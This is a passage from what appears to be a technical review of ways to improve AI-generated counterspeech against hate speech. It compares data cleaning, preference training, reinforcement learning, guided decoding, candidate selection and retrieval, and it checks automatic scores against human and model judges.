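Once a team knows why a score got worse, it can clean the training data, change what the training rewards, steer the model as it generates text, or put better information in the prompt. Most of these remedies have improved their target score in at least one experiment. Their effects on the other scores are harder to judge, because most researchers checked only some of those scores and only Cima and colleagues measured readability.

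### Clean the data before training

If a model has learned rudeness from its examples, the obvious remedy is to delete the rude ones. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, tested this on general chatbots, not on counterspeech models. They mixed 12,000 toxic exchanges into 28,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on the mixture. The model then answered 1,000 toxic messages, and a classifier counted the toxic answers. The researchers compared three remedies:

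- Filtering deletes every exchange that a toxicity classifier flags.
- Rewriting keeps the toxic message but replaces the flagged answer, either with a stock sentence or with an empathetic answer that another language model writes for that message.
- Rewriting with preference training adds a second stage, which teaches the model to prefer each new answer to the toxic one it replaced.

| Training data | Toxic answers | Perplexity |
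|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges only | 8.8% | 4.27 |
| Mixture, no remedy | 50.8% | 5.31 |
| Filtered | 28.2% | not published |
| Rewritten with the stock sentence | 0.9% | 5.21 |
| Rewritten individually | 7.1% | 4.82 |
| Rewritten individually, then preference training | 1.2% | 6.22 |

Filtering left more than a quarter of the answers toxic because the classifier missed some of the toxic examples. Perspective did about as well as the classifier in the table (29% of answers were toxic), and OpenAI's moderation service did worse (38%). For counterspeech, rewriting has the advantage of keeping examples of how to answer toxic messages in the training data, whereas filtering removes the message along with the answer.

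The stock sentence, an admission of not knowing what to say with thanks to the user for sharing, gave the lowest toxicity without preference training. But a counterspeech model receives only hateful posts, so it could learn to give this answer to all of them. Its replies would then have very low toxicity but almost no diversity. Cheruvu and colleagues did not measure diversity.

Preference training also made the model worse at predicting what a person would say in ordinary conversation, raising its perplexity from 4.82 to 6.22.

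In a second test, the toxic answers were harder to spot, and many agreed with a toxic message. When the researchers weakened the classifier so that it caught only 15% of the answers that agreed, the full procedure still left 46% of the model's output toxic, compared with about 60% without it. Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that their method tolerates classifiers this poor, but that holds only for the two less common kinds of toxicity they tested. Agreeing with hate is the worst failure for a counterspeech model, and a toxicity classifier easily misses it when the wording is polite.

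A filter on counterspeech data could also delete good replies that quote an insult. This would remove some of the most specific examples and could lower relevance. A person should read the flagged replies before anyone deletes or rewrites them.

### Train on better and worse replies

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model only replies to imitate. Preference training shows it two replies to the same post and tells it which is better. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss for one post x, with a chosen reply c and a rejected reply r, is:

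L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(c | x) / π₀(c | x) ) − log( π(r | x) / π₀(r | x) ) ] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the copy, and a smaller β allows more drift.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and cuts the rejected reply's probability to a tenth, the loss falls to 0.55 with β at 0.1. It would fall by the same amount if the chosen reply became half as likely and the rejected one 40 times less likely, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes. The loss can therefore improve while the model becomes less likely to write the chosen reply.

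Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, fine-tuned Llama 3 with LoRA on the 2025 shared task's pairs and then applied DPO for their entry. They used the human replies as the chosen responses and had GPT-4o write the rejected ones by asking it for a sentence or two in support of each hateful post.

| Language | Judge's score, before and after DPO | ROUGE-L, before and after | Length, before and after |
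|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 → 1,191.0 | 48.3 → 51.8 | 30.4 → 43.0 |
| Italian | 830.0 → 1,004.0 | 42.6 → 47.5 | 32.0 → 40.7 |
| Basque | 1,107.5 → 1,145.0 | 25.6 → 30.9 | 24.8 → 29.6 |
| Spanish | 894.5 → 873.0 | 45.6 → 45.3 | 35.1 → 43.8 |

The model judge preferred the DPO version in three languages, and overlap with the human replies rose in the same three. But the replies also became 19% to 41% longer, and the competition entry that the judge scored highest in English had far longer replies than the rest. Part of the gain may therefore come from the added length. DPO also seemed to harm the instruction-following version of Llama 3 in validation tests, so Wadhwa and colleagues entered only the base version.

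An example from Wadhwa and colleagues raises a concern about truthfulness. Before DPO, the model answered a post that called all Muslims criminals by saying that a violent minority doesn't make all Muslims guilty. Afterwards, it wrote that "the majority of ISIS are not Muslims". Wadhwa and colleagues present the second reply as better because it uses the background material, but that material only quotes Muslims who disown ISIS, so the second reply is harder to defend than the first, though more assertive.

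The choice of rejected replies probably limited what DPO could repair. Rejecting replies that support hate teaches a model to oppose hate, which the fine-tuned model was already doing. A team whose model writes unframed replies would do better to use unframed replies as the rejected examples, and a team with a toxicity problem would do better to use rude counterspeech. The two replies in each pair should be about the same length, or the model may learn to write longer or shorter replies instead.

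### Keep preference training from narrowing the replies

Preference training tends to make a model repeat itself. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, trace this to the objective behind both DPO and reinforcement learning. The best possible solution to that objective gives each reply a new probability:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the factual reply to the invented post about lazy immigrants earns a reward of 1.0 and the empathetic one 0.9, and the model was equally likely to write either. With β at 1, the split becomes 52% to 48%. With β at 0.1 it is 73% to 27%, and at 0.02 it is 99.3% to 0.7%, so a small difference in reward nearly eliminates a good answer. Raising β preserves variety, but it also keeps the model closer to its original behavior,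 including its faults.

Lanchantin and colleagues leave the DPO loss alone and change how they pick the pairs:

1. The model writes many responses to one prompt.
2. A reward model, which is a program trained to rate responses, scores them all.
3. The program sets aside the responses near the top of the range and those near the bottom.
4. The chosen response is the most unusual one in the top group.
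5. The rejected response is the most ordinary one in the bottom group.

"Unusual" can mean that the model gives the response a low probability, that the response's words are rare among the other responses, or that another language model identifies it as unusual.

In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B generated characters with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Without extra training, it named more than 10% of them Astrid, and standard DPO made the names even less varied. The new method produced attributes that were up to 45.6% more varied than DPO's and of better quality. In a story-writing task, it raised diversity by 74.6%.

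This method may not work as well for counterspeech. In the character task, a response passed if it had the right format, which a program can check without error. No program can check as reliably whether a reply challenges a hateful post, and among replies that the reward model wrongly scores highly, the most unusual could well be nonsense.

### Reward the model for what a classifier likes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This method doesn't need rejected examples, but the model will exploit any weakness in the scoring. Most of these experiments date from 2024 and use small or old models.

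CoARL, the system in Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, applies reinforcement learning as the last of three stages. First, the language model FLAN-T5 learns to explain hateful statements, including whom they target and how they might make that group feel. Next, LoRA trains it on 9,532 replies of four types: informative, positive, questioning and denouncing. In the third stage, three classifiers score every new reply:

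reward = [ (1 − stance)/2 + argument quality + (1 − toxicity) ] / 3

The stance score ranges from −1 (the reply opposes the post) to 1 (the reply supports it), and the other two scores range from 0 to 1. Training also penalizes the model for moving too far from the second-stage model, which discourages extreme changes that only raise the reward.

When scores are averaged, a high score on one quality can offset a low score on another. A reply with a stance of −0.2, a quality of 0.8 and a toxicity of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.77. A far ruder but better argued reply, with a stance of −0.5, a quality of 0.95 and a toxicity of 0.4, gets the same reward. A team with a firm limit on toxicity would need to give every reply above that limit a reward of zero.

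Hengle and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time, which makes this some of the clearest evidence for any remedy here.

| Version | Toxicity | Argument quality | ROUGE-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | 0.101 | 0.815 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| Without the toxicity reward | 0.107 | 0.823 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Full reward | 0.067 | 0.824 | 0.251 | 0.244 |

The toxicity reward cut toxicity by about a third and barely reduced overlap with the human replies, as measured by METEOR, which also counts synonyms. Rewarding only stance and argument quality didn't make the replies any politer. Thirty-five people compared the full version with the one without reinforcement learning, and the full version's arguments were judged stronger 81% of the time. But nobody rated politeness or measured diversity.

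Models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were still more toxic than GPT-3.5, which had a toxicity of 0.038 when prompted without examples. The published figures for GPT-4 are identical to GPT-3.5's on every measure, almost certainly because of a copying error, so they can't support a comparison.

Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, rewarded replies based on predictions of how the conversation would continue. They trained one classifier on Reddit threads to predict whether the conversation would stay civil, and another to predict whether the hateful commenter would return without further hate. Each reply received 2, 1 or 0 points for a good, middling or bad prediction, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

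They applied this to Llama 2 7B before and after fine-tuning on the Reddit intervention data. Text quality in this table combines grammar, focus and lack of repetition within a reply. Word variety is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words across about 2,800 replies.

| Model | Predicted to keep things civil | Text quality | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 11% | 0.77 | 0.03 |
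| Fine-tuned, then rewarded for civility | 30% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded for a hate-free return | 18% | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Untuned, then rewarded for civility | 77% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Human replies | 27% | 0.74 | 0.09 |

The model with the best text quality kept a third of its original word variety, and the model rewarded for civility had almost none. If the civility model's replies were as long as the human ones, about 16 words, it used at most about 225 different words across all 2,800 replies. It probably repeated a few safe sentences. The quality score is calculated for each reply separately, so repetition across replies doesn't lower it.

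The classifiers that supplied the reward also scored the result, so the rise in predicted civility was to be expected. They are also not very accurate, and two people who rated 50 replies from each of three methods ranked the methods differently. The raters judged 80% of the replies from a model fine-tuned on CONAN to be effective, compared with 72% from a model given reinforcement learning without fine-tuning. The classifier predicted that 23% of the fine-tuned model's replies would keep the conversation civil, compared with 77% for the other model. The human ratings differ by only four replies, but they don't support the classifier's much higher score for the model given reinforcement learning.

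### Train a prefix

Prefix learning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a short sequence of vectors, called a prefix, which the model processes along with the post. A team can therefore keep one prefix for empathetic replies and another for factual ones, and swap them as needed.

In 2025, Aswini Kumar and colleagues presented HiPPrO, which learns prefixes for several attributes of a reply at once. *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) compares it with other systems on 489 hateful posts. HiPPrO had a toxicity of 0.018 and a diversity of 0.809. Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary LoRA training matched HiPPrO's toxicity, had a higher diversity of 0.860, and produced replies that overlapped more with the human ones. The systems use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prefixes, but it gives a team with a working LoRA set-up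 little reason to switch.

### Steer the model word by word

A team that cannot retrain its model can change the probabilities while the model writes. Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *COUNTERGEDI*, did this with a second, smaller model as a guide:

new probability of a word ∝ model's probability × (guide's probability that the text is non-toxic)^ω

The guide is a GPT-2 model that has learned to predict both toxic and non-toxic comments. For each candidate word, it compares how likely the text so far plus that word would be in a toxic comment and in a non-toxic one. If the text is four times as likely in a toxic comment, the guide gives it a 1 in 5 chance of being non-toxic. The exponent ω sets the strength of the guidance.

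Take the three first words from the earlier decoding example, where "You" leads to an insult.

| First word | Model alone | Guide: non-toxic | Guided, ω = 1 | Guided, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Why | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| You | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Guidance with ω at 1 cut insults from one reply in 11 to one in 47, while the chance that two replies open with the same word rose only from 51% to 58%. Halving the temperature cut insults a little further, to one in 63, but raised that chance to 77%. Guidance can reduce variety less because it lowers the probability of rude words, while a low temperature suppresses all unlikely words, including good ones.

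In the actual system, the model writes its first ten tokens without guidance so that the guide has some text to evaluate. The guide therefore would not prevent an insulting opening. Its only input is the reply, so it may also steer the model away from the word "lazy" even in a sentence written to object to it.

Saha and colleagues guided a DialoGPT model after fine-tuning it on each of three datasets. These are the results when they steered it away from toxicity:

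| Training data | Non-toxicity score | Overlap with human replies (0–100) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN | 0.64 → 0.68 | 12.7 → 13.8 | 0.78 → 0.83 |
| Reddit interventions | 0.82 → 0.87 | 6.9 → 8.1 | 0.75 → 0.72 |
| Gab interventions | 0.81 → 0.85 | 7.7 → 8.7 | 0.80 → 0.85 |

The gains were small but consistent, and only fluency on the Reddit data got worse. Because the gains were too small for a human test, Saha and colleagues asked people to rate politeness and emotions instead. On a scale from 0 to 5, guidance towards politeness raised politeness ratings from 2.66 to 3.50 for Reddit and from 2.17 to 3.21 for Gab. The researchers published no diversity scores for the guided replies.

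Steering a model towards an emotion can make its replies irrelevant. When guided towards joy, the model answered a post containing a slur for disabled people with wishes for fun and cool weather and the advice to "keep hydrated". Without guidance, it objected to the slur. Guidance based only on how joyful text sounds cannot keep a reply on topic.

### Write several replies and choose one

In 2021, Wanzheng Zhu and Suma Bhat proposed a pipeline called Generate, Prune, Select. A small network generates a large pool of varied candidate replies. A classifier then removes the ungrammatical ones, and a program picks the reply that best matches the hateful post in meaning.

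Saha and colleagues compared the pipeline with their unguided DialoGPT. On CONAN, the pipeline's replies overlapped more with the human replies (41.5 against 12.7) but were less diverse (0.60 against 0.80) and less novel (0.18 against 0.84). They were also less diverse on the Reddit data (0.47 against 0.74) and the Gab data (0.41 against 0.72). The low novelty suggests that many of the pipeline's candidates were close copies of training replies. Such copies would have scored well in the test because Saha and colleagues split the CONAN pairs at random and each post has several replies. The relevance gain is also doubtful because DialoGPT had higher METEOR scores on all three datasets.

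Today's models can generate the candidates themselves. Hong and colleagues used untuned Llama 2 to generate one, five or ten replies to each comment, then selected the best with their civility classifier. The share of comments with a reply predicted to keep the conversation civil rose from 23% with one candidate to 55% with five and 69% with ten. When they also prompted the model to keep the conversation civil, the shares were 54%, 81% and 86%. In both cases, most of the gain came from increasing the number of candidates from one to five.

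People were less impressed by the selected replies. They found 88% of a sample relevant, more than for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but only 50% suitable. Many were essays, letters or whole invented conversations. The classifier did not assess format, so a team that selects replies this way also needs a simple check on length and form.

Generating several candidate replies and selecting a framed one could repair the loss of framing that Cima and colleagues found. About 80% of the replies from their model trained on Multi-target CONAN and Reddit conversations were unframed. If every attempt had the same independent chance, five candidates would include at least one framed reply for 67% of posts, and ten would for 89%. These figures would be lower if the model gave some posts only unframed replies, which is likely. The team could first discard candidates above its toxicity ceiling,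 then choose the framed reply least like those it has recently posted. Without that last step, selection would favour the same stock moderation phrases and reduce diversity again.

### Put better information in the prompt

The most recent work mostly leaves the language model's weights alone and gives it more to work with. Nath and colleagues published their system, FIRE, in August 2026. It handles a hateful post in four steps:

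1. A small search model finds similar posts in a collection of annotated examples.
2. A language model with 1.7 billion weights identifies the group under attack and assigns the post to one of five categories: misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy theory, dehumanisation or non-factual hate. It also writes a search query.
3. For the first three categories, a program runs the query and collects evidence from the web.
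4. A second model of the same size writes the reply, using the analysis, the examples and the evidence.

Only the search model needs training. These are the results with and without the web search, alongside Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training:

| System | Factual support | Toxicity | Diversity | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 0.969 | 0.016 | 0.873 | 0.294 |
| FIRE without web search | 0.832 | 0.017 | 0.866 | 0.277 |
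| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.623 | 0.018 | 0.860 | 0.316 |

Adding the search improved all four scores, although the gains in toxicity and diversity are tiny. The comparison with Llama is less reliable. For Llama and three other fine-tuned models, the factual score is identical to the score for choosing the right category, which looks like another copying error. Also, because the factual score measures whether one particular set of evidence supports the reply, a model that never saw this evidence could lose points for a true statement that the evidence doesn't cover.

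Thirty people preferred FIRE's replies to the fine-tuned Llama's between 86% and 93% of the time, depending on the criterion. But the example from FIRE that Nath and colleagues print would be hard to read for someone scrolling past. It uses 52 words, including "compatibility", "complexity" and "Islamophobia", to answer the claim that no Muslims are compatible with Western society. It scores about −24 on the Flesch formula, compared with 19 for Llama's 17-word reply. It also cites London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, as a Muslim who "has integrated into Western societies". Khan is real evidence against the claim, but he was born in London, so describing him as integrated partly accepts the post's premise.

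Giving a model more evidence does not always improve its score. In the shared task, Russo also tested a version that received all five background sentences and had to choose among them. In English, the judge gave it 999.5 points, compared with 1,145.5 for the version that received only the two highest-ranked sentences. The average gap across the four languages was similar.

Conversation context is another easy addition. It improved all four scores, including readability, for Cima and colleagues' model trained on Multi-target CONAN. However, their model with added Reddit training produced more failed replies when given context. A team that adds context should therefore recount failed replies as well as recalculate the scores.

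In September 2026, Damo and colleagues tested whether an explicit analysis of the stereotype would make generic replies more specific. People labelled 496 hateful posts in English, Spanish and Italian by the kind of trait each post attributed to a group, and by whether it attributed the trait to everyone, to most members or to the group's nature. For the invented post, the labels might be "economic drain" and "most members". A model also wrote out each post's implied claim in a short sentence, which people corrected.

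Three people per language then rated replies to 25 posts by Ministral, the best of the models tested. These are the English averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Information in the prompt | Specificity | Strength of argument | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 4.31 | 3.24 | 4.61 | 3.89 |
| Post and implied claim | 3.96 | 2.79 | 4.65 | 3.64 |
| Post and stereotype labels | 4.87 | 4.36 | 4.56 | 4.53 |
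| All of these | 4.83 | 4.57 | 4.63 | 4.63 |

The labels made the replies more specific and better argued without making them less respectful. The implied claim alone made them worse. Results in Spanish and Italian were similar, except that the implied claim made little difference in Spanish. Exact duplicates remained rare, but this is weak evidence of diversity, because two replies can share nearly all their wording without being identical.

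Factuality rose the most, from 2.81 to 4.39, but raters scored how many specific facts a reply contained, not whether they were true. Longer replies have room for more facts. In an example about abortion, translated from Italian, the reply grew from 81 to 182 words. It also denied that women who have abortions are criminals, although the post had never called them criminals. The accusation seems to have come from the label "moral and criminal threat". In everyday use, a program would have to supply these labels, and any mistake could put a new slur into the conversation.

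### Compare the remedies

This table lists readability as a risk only where replies or published examples became longer or wordier.

| Method | Score it targets | Score at risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering toxic examples | Toxicity | Relevance, if the filter deletes replies that quote insults | Limited benefit in chatbots; no counterspeech test |
| Rewriting toxic examples, with or without DPO | Toxicity | Diversity | Strong in chatbots (Cheruvu and colleagues); no counterspeech test |
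| DPO against replies that support hate | Similarity to human replies | Readability; also truthfulness | Weak: longer replies may explain the judge's preference |
| DPO with unusual chosen responses | Diversity | Relevance, if the reward model is poor | Good for invented characters (Lanchantin and colleagues); no counterspeech test |
| Reinforcement learning with a toxicity reward | Toxicity | Diversity, which nobody measured | Moderate: removing the reward removes the gain |
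| Reinforcement learning on predicted outcomes | Civility of the later conversation | Diversity | Moderate for the loss of variety, weak for the benefit |
| Prefix learning | Type and tone of reply | Unclear | Weak: one comparison between different models |
| Guided decoding | Toxicity or politeness | Relevance, especially with emotions | Moderate, but the gains are small and the model is old |
| Generate, then select | Whatever the selector measures | Diversity | Moderate for hitting the selector's target, weak for better replies |
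| Retrieved evidence | Factual support | Readability | Moderate: a direct test with and without search |
| Conversation context | All four scores | None of the four, but framing can suffer | Moderate for one older model |
| Stereotype analysis | Relevance | Readability | Moderate: three languages, but only 25 rated posts in each |

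## Check the scores against human judgement and live trials

Teams use automatic scores as a proxy for whether people think a reply is good and whether it changes anyone's behaviour, which are both harder to measure. In an experiment with almost 4,800 raters, people preferred untuned models, including two that the automatic measures had ranked among the worst. Researchers have also posted counterspeech to real users of Twitter (now X), but none of the trials described here shows that a better score for relevance, diversity, toxicity or readability makes a reply more effective.

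### What the crowd preferred

Cima and colleagues recruited 4,797 paid participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of these, 2,444 saw only a toxic comment and a reply to it. The other 2,353 also saw the name of the forum, the previous message and a summary of the comment's author. All participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the reply was relevant, adequate (suitable as counterspeech), truthful and written by AI. They also judged whether it would persuade the comment's author to return in a civil manner, and whether it would steer the conversation back to civility.

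People couldn't rate all 36 configurations, so Cima and colleagues chose seven. They took the best and the worst in their combined automatic ranking from each of three groups: configurations that adapt to the forum or conversation, those that personalise the reply for the author, and those that do both. The seventh was the plain untuned model. From each configuration they picked the 20 replies whose automatic scores were closest to its average, 140 in total. Each person rated 14.

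Whether or not they saw the context, people rated the four fine-tuned configurations below the plain untuned model for relevance, adequacy, truthfulness and persuasiveness. The untuned model did best when its prompt included more information. Among people who saw no context, it scored significantly higher than the plain version for adequacy and for persuading the author when the prompt included earlier messages and the author's posts. Among people who saw the context, it scored significantly higher for persuading the author when the prompt included only earlier messages. Both configurations had come last in their group in the automatic ranking.

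The four scores in this report differ in how often they agree with the human raters. Pairing each of the three untuned configurations with each of the four fine-tuned ones gives 12 comparisons, and the raters in effect favoured the untuned model on adequacy and persuasiveness in all of them. The untuned model also has the better average toxicity score in all 12. It has the better relevance score, measured by word overlap with the post, in six, which is no better than chance. The fine-tuned model has the better diversity and readability scores in every comparison.

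Diversity and readability can still matter. Someone who reads only about two replies from a configuration can't tell that its replies are repetitive, so the ratings don't measure diversity. The raters were also paid to read every reply to the end, while a user scrolling past may give up on a long one.

The raters seem to have preferred replies that sounded like a moderator's. Across the seven configurations, average adequacy rose with the use of imperatives such as "please refrain", with a rank correlation of 0.93. The instructions may have encouraged this preference, because they defined counterspeech as a reply meant to encourage respectful and constructive communication, which fits a moderator's appeal better than a blunt factual rebuttal. The ratings are not evidence that the raters penalised rudeness, since even the most toxic of the 140 replies had a toxicity score of only 0.41.

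Raters also found replies dominated by anger significantly less persuasive than others, and gave the highest median scores to replies dominated by trust or anticipation. Joyful replies scored fairly low, especially on how well they steered the conversation, perhaps because they sound out of place in an argument.

### Sounding human is a separate quality

The fine-tuned models did win on one question. People thought their replies were less likely to come from an AI.

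*Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) found that both people and classifiers can tell machine-written counterspeech from human-written counterspeech, and that the two differ in linguistic style, politeness and specificity. This may explain why the untuned models did well on adequacy but sounded artificial. Their careful politeness suits an intervention, but few ordinary users write that way.

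A team that trains a model to sound more human may therefore remove features that raters like. Whether sounding human matters more than having those features depends on where the reply appears. People won't be surprised if a moderator's account sounds official, but they may become suspicious if an apparently ordinary user sounds like a customer service department. Raters on Mechanical Turk can't settle this, because they were judging someone else's reaction and had no reason to feel deceived.

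### How much the mismatch proves

To compare the automatic ranking with the raters' ranking, Cima and colleagues used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that two rankings are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they agree on half the pairs. Seven configurations form 21 pairs, so, assuming no ties, readers can calculate from each published value how many pairs the two rankings agree on.

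| Rankings compared | τ | Same order | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters without context and raters with context | 0.62 | 17 | 4 |
| Automatic ranking and raters without context | −0.05 | 10 | 11 |
| Automatic ranking and raters with context | −0.43 | 6 | 15 |
| Automatic ranking using BERTScore and raters with context | −0.71 | 3 | 18 |

With so few configurations, even large values of τ can arise by chance. Two random orderings of seven items would give a τ at least as far from zero as −0.43 about 24% of the time, and one at least as far as −0.71 only 3% of the time. But −0.71 is the most extreme of six results, because Cima and colleagues compared three versions of the automatic ranking with two groups of raters.

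The strong negative correlations are a good reason not to choose a model by the combined ranking. They are much weaker evidence that people reliably prefer the models it ranks low, although Cima and colleagues suggest that the correlations could help to build a program that predicts human ratings. The choice of configurations also limits the result, because they came from the extremes of the ranking. Three of the top places went to fine-tuned models, so most of the disagreement is about whether fine-tuning helped.

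The ranking that failed isn't the same as the four scores, either, as they make up only four of its seven measures.

The raters hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.004. Two people who rated the same reply gave it the same mark only 29% of the time. Cima and colleagues suggest that people want different things from counterspeech. Some of the raters, who earned $0.70 each, may also have been inattentive, although anyone who got a control question wrong or gave the same answer throughout was excluded.

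Averaging removes much of this noise. If each person rated two replies per configuration, every configuration received about 4,900 ratings from the people without context alone, which is enough to detect small differences. Individual replies are another matter. About 244 of these people rated each one. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable an average becomes as the number of raters k grows, and with alpha as the agreement between single raters it gives:

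reliability = k × alpha / [1 + (k − 1) × alpha] = 244 × 0.004 / (1 + 243 × 0.004) ≈ 0.5

On a scale from 0 to 1, that is poor for so many ratings. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing a configuration than for choosing which reply to post.

Two features of the sampling also affect the comparison. Cima and colleagues chose the replies separately for each configuration, so each set of 20 didn't necessarily answer the same comments. They also chose typical replies, which excluded the worst ones. None of the 140 exceeded the toxicity threshold, although between 3% and 13% of all replies from the fine-tuned configurations did. Raters would probably have liked the fine-tuned models even less if they had seen those replies.

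### Why a smaller study found a correlation

Muhammad and colleagues found weak agreement among 54 raters, though it was clearly better than in the larger experiment. Each rater had to pass a five-question test before judging replies from all six small models to five hateful posts. For relevance and coherence, they sorted replies into five categories, from gibberish to relevant and specific. For quality, the categories ran from support for the hate speech to empathy. Fleiss' kappa, which also treats 0 as chance agreement, was 0.23 for relevance and 0.19 for quality.

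BERTScore and BLEURT, which compare a generated reply with a human one, each had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with rated relevance. For quality, the correlation was 0.43 for BLEURT and a statistically non-significant 0.30 for BERTScore.

This doesn't contradict the experiment by Cima and colleagues, because the two teams tested different things. None of the seven measures in the combined ranking compares a reply with a human answer to the same post. The small models also made the task easier for a metric, because some of them wrote gibberish or agreed with the post. A metric could reach a respectable correlation just by scoring those replies below sensible ones. All the models in Cima and colleagues' experiment could write fluently, so the raters were choosing between different kinds of competent reply. Judging whether a reply is on topic is also easier than judging whether it would persuade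 a stranger.

Even among the small models, the metrics did not reflect a large difference in relevance. People judged 98.5% of the replies from SmolLM 1.7B to be at least generally relevant, compared with 68.1% for SmolLM 135M, but the models' average BLEURT scores were almost the same, at 0.30 and 0.31 respectively.

The correlation of 0.5 is also uncertain. The published p-values fit a sample of about 30 replies, which is how many there would be if six models each answered the same five posts. With 30 replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73, so the true correlation could be weak or strong.

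Muhammad and colleagues publish correlations only for BERTScore and BLEURT, but their averages allow a rough check on toxicity. These figures cover the replies that people rated, all generated from prompts with one example.

| Model | Average toxicity | Rated constructive or empathetic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.01 | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02 | 78% |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 0.05 | 70% |
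| SmolLM 360M | 0.09 | 21% |
| SmolLM 135M | 0.12 | 24% |

Apart from the last two models, the least toxic models are also the ones people rated best. Toxicity is therefore the only one of the four scores that agrees with human judgement in both experiments. But toxicity may not have caused the ratings in either, because the smallest models are bad at almost everything and their toxicity may rise along with their other faults.

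To save time, Muhammad and colleagues had people rate only the replies from the method with the best total automatic score, which left out the fine-tuned models. The study therefore can't show whether people would have disagreed with fine-tuning's low automatic scores.

### Let a model be the judge

If formulas miss what people care about, a language model might do better. To test this, *CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,926 replies that five systems had written to about 2,200 hateful posts. Five people who had researched hate speech rated every reply for relevance, aggressiveness, coherence of argument and suitability for use without editing. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.473 after a first round to 0.681 after a second. People can evidently agree about counterspeech, at least when they are a few specialists working to shared definitions.

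The table shows how closely several automatic methods followed the experts' ratings of individual replies, as rank correlations.

| Method | Relevance | Aggressiveness | Coherence | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L against a human reply | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore against a human reply | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Mistral as judge, simple prompt | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
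| GPT-4 as judge, simple prompt | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 as judge, calibrated prompt | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

BERTScore's correlation with relevance is only 0.22 when measured on thousands of replies instead of about 30. This is within the smaller study's range of uncertainty, and probably closer to what a team should expect. The negative figures for aggressiveness aren't necessarily failures, since a reply that resembles a human one ought to be less aggressive.

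The toxicity classifier Detoxify's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with rated aggressiveness. A toxicity score can therefore be useful for comparing models' averages but unreliable for judging a single reply, which matters to anyone using it as a filter.

GPT-4 did best once Hengle and colleagues had calibrated its instructions, which took four steps:

1. They set aside 500 replies with the experts' ratings.
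2. A language model read some of these examples and drafted several sets of scoring rules.
3. The researchers kept the drafts whose scores best matched the experts'.
4. They showed the model the three replies on which it disagreed most with the experts, asked it to revise the rules, and kept the best versions.

A team could do the same with its own raters, but the calibrated judge would then learn their standards, which other people may not share. The five experts were all between 20 and 30, and four were men. GPT-4 had also written some of the replies it judged, so it may have favoured its own style.

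Hengle and colleagues also asked people to rank several replies to the same post, and compared these rankings with the judges' total scores. The judges scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. Hengle and colleagues call this excellent, but short lists get high NDCG scores even when their order is random. In the simplest form of NDCG, with one point for the worst reply, two for the next and so on, a random order of three to five replies would also average between 0.86 and 0.90. The correlations in the table are much better evidence that model judges work.

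In 2024, Irune Zubiaga, Aitor Soroa and Rodrigo Agerri proposed having a judge compare two replies at a time instead of marking each one. The results rank the models, as in a tournament. This avoids having to decide what three out of five means, but it doesn't remove the judge's biases. If the judge prefers long replies, as the one in the 2025 shared task may have done, the model that writes the longest replies will keep winning.

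### Test whether a score ranks models correctly

Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) argue in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation* that a team that only wants to know which configuration is best should check whether the classifier ranks models in the same order as people do. The classifier doesn't need to score every reply perfectly for this purpose.

Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise four strategies in a reply (presenting facts, denouncing, showing empathy and pointing out hypocrisy) and the reply's stance towards the post's author. They tested each classifier on 100 replies that five people had labelled. F1, the usual measure of success in such a test, combines the share of cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

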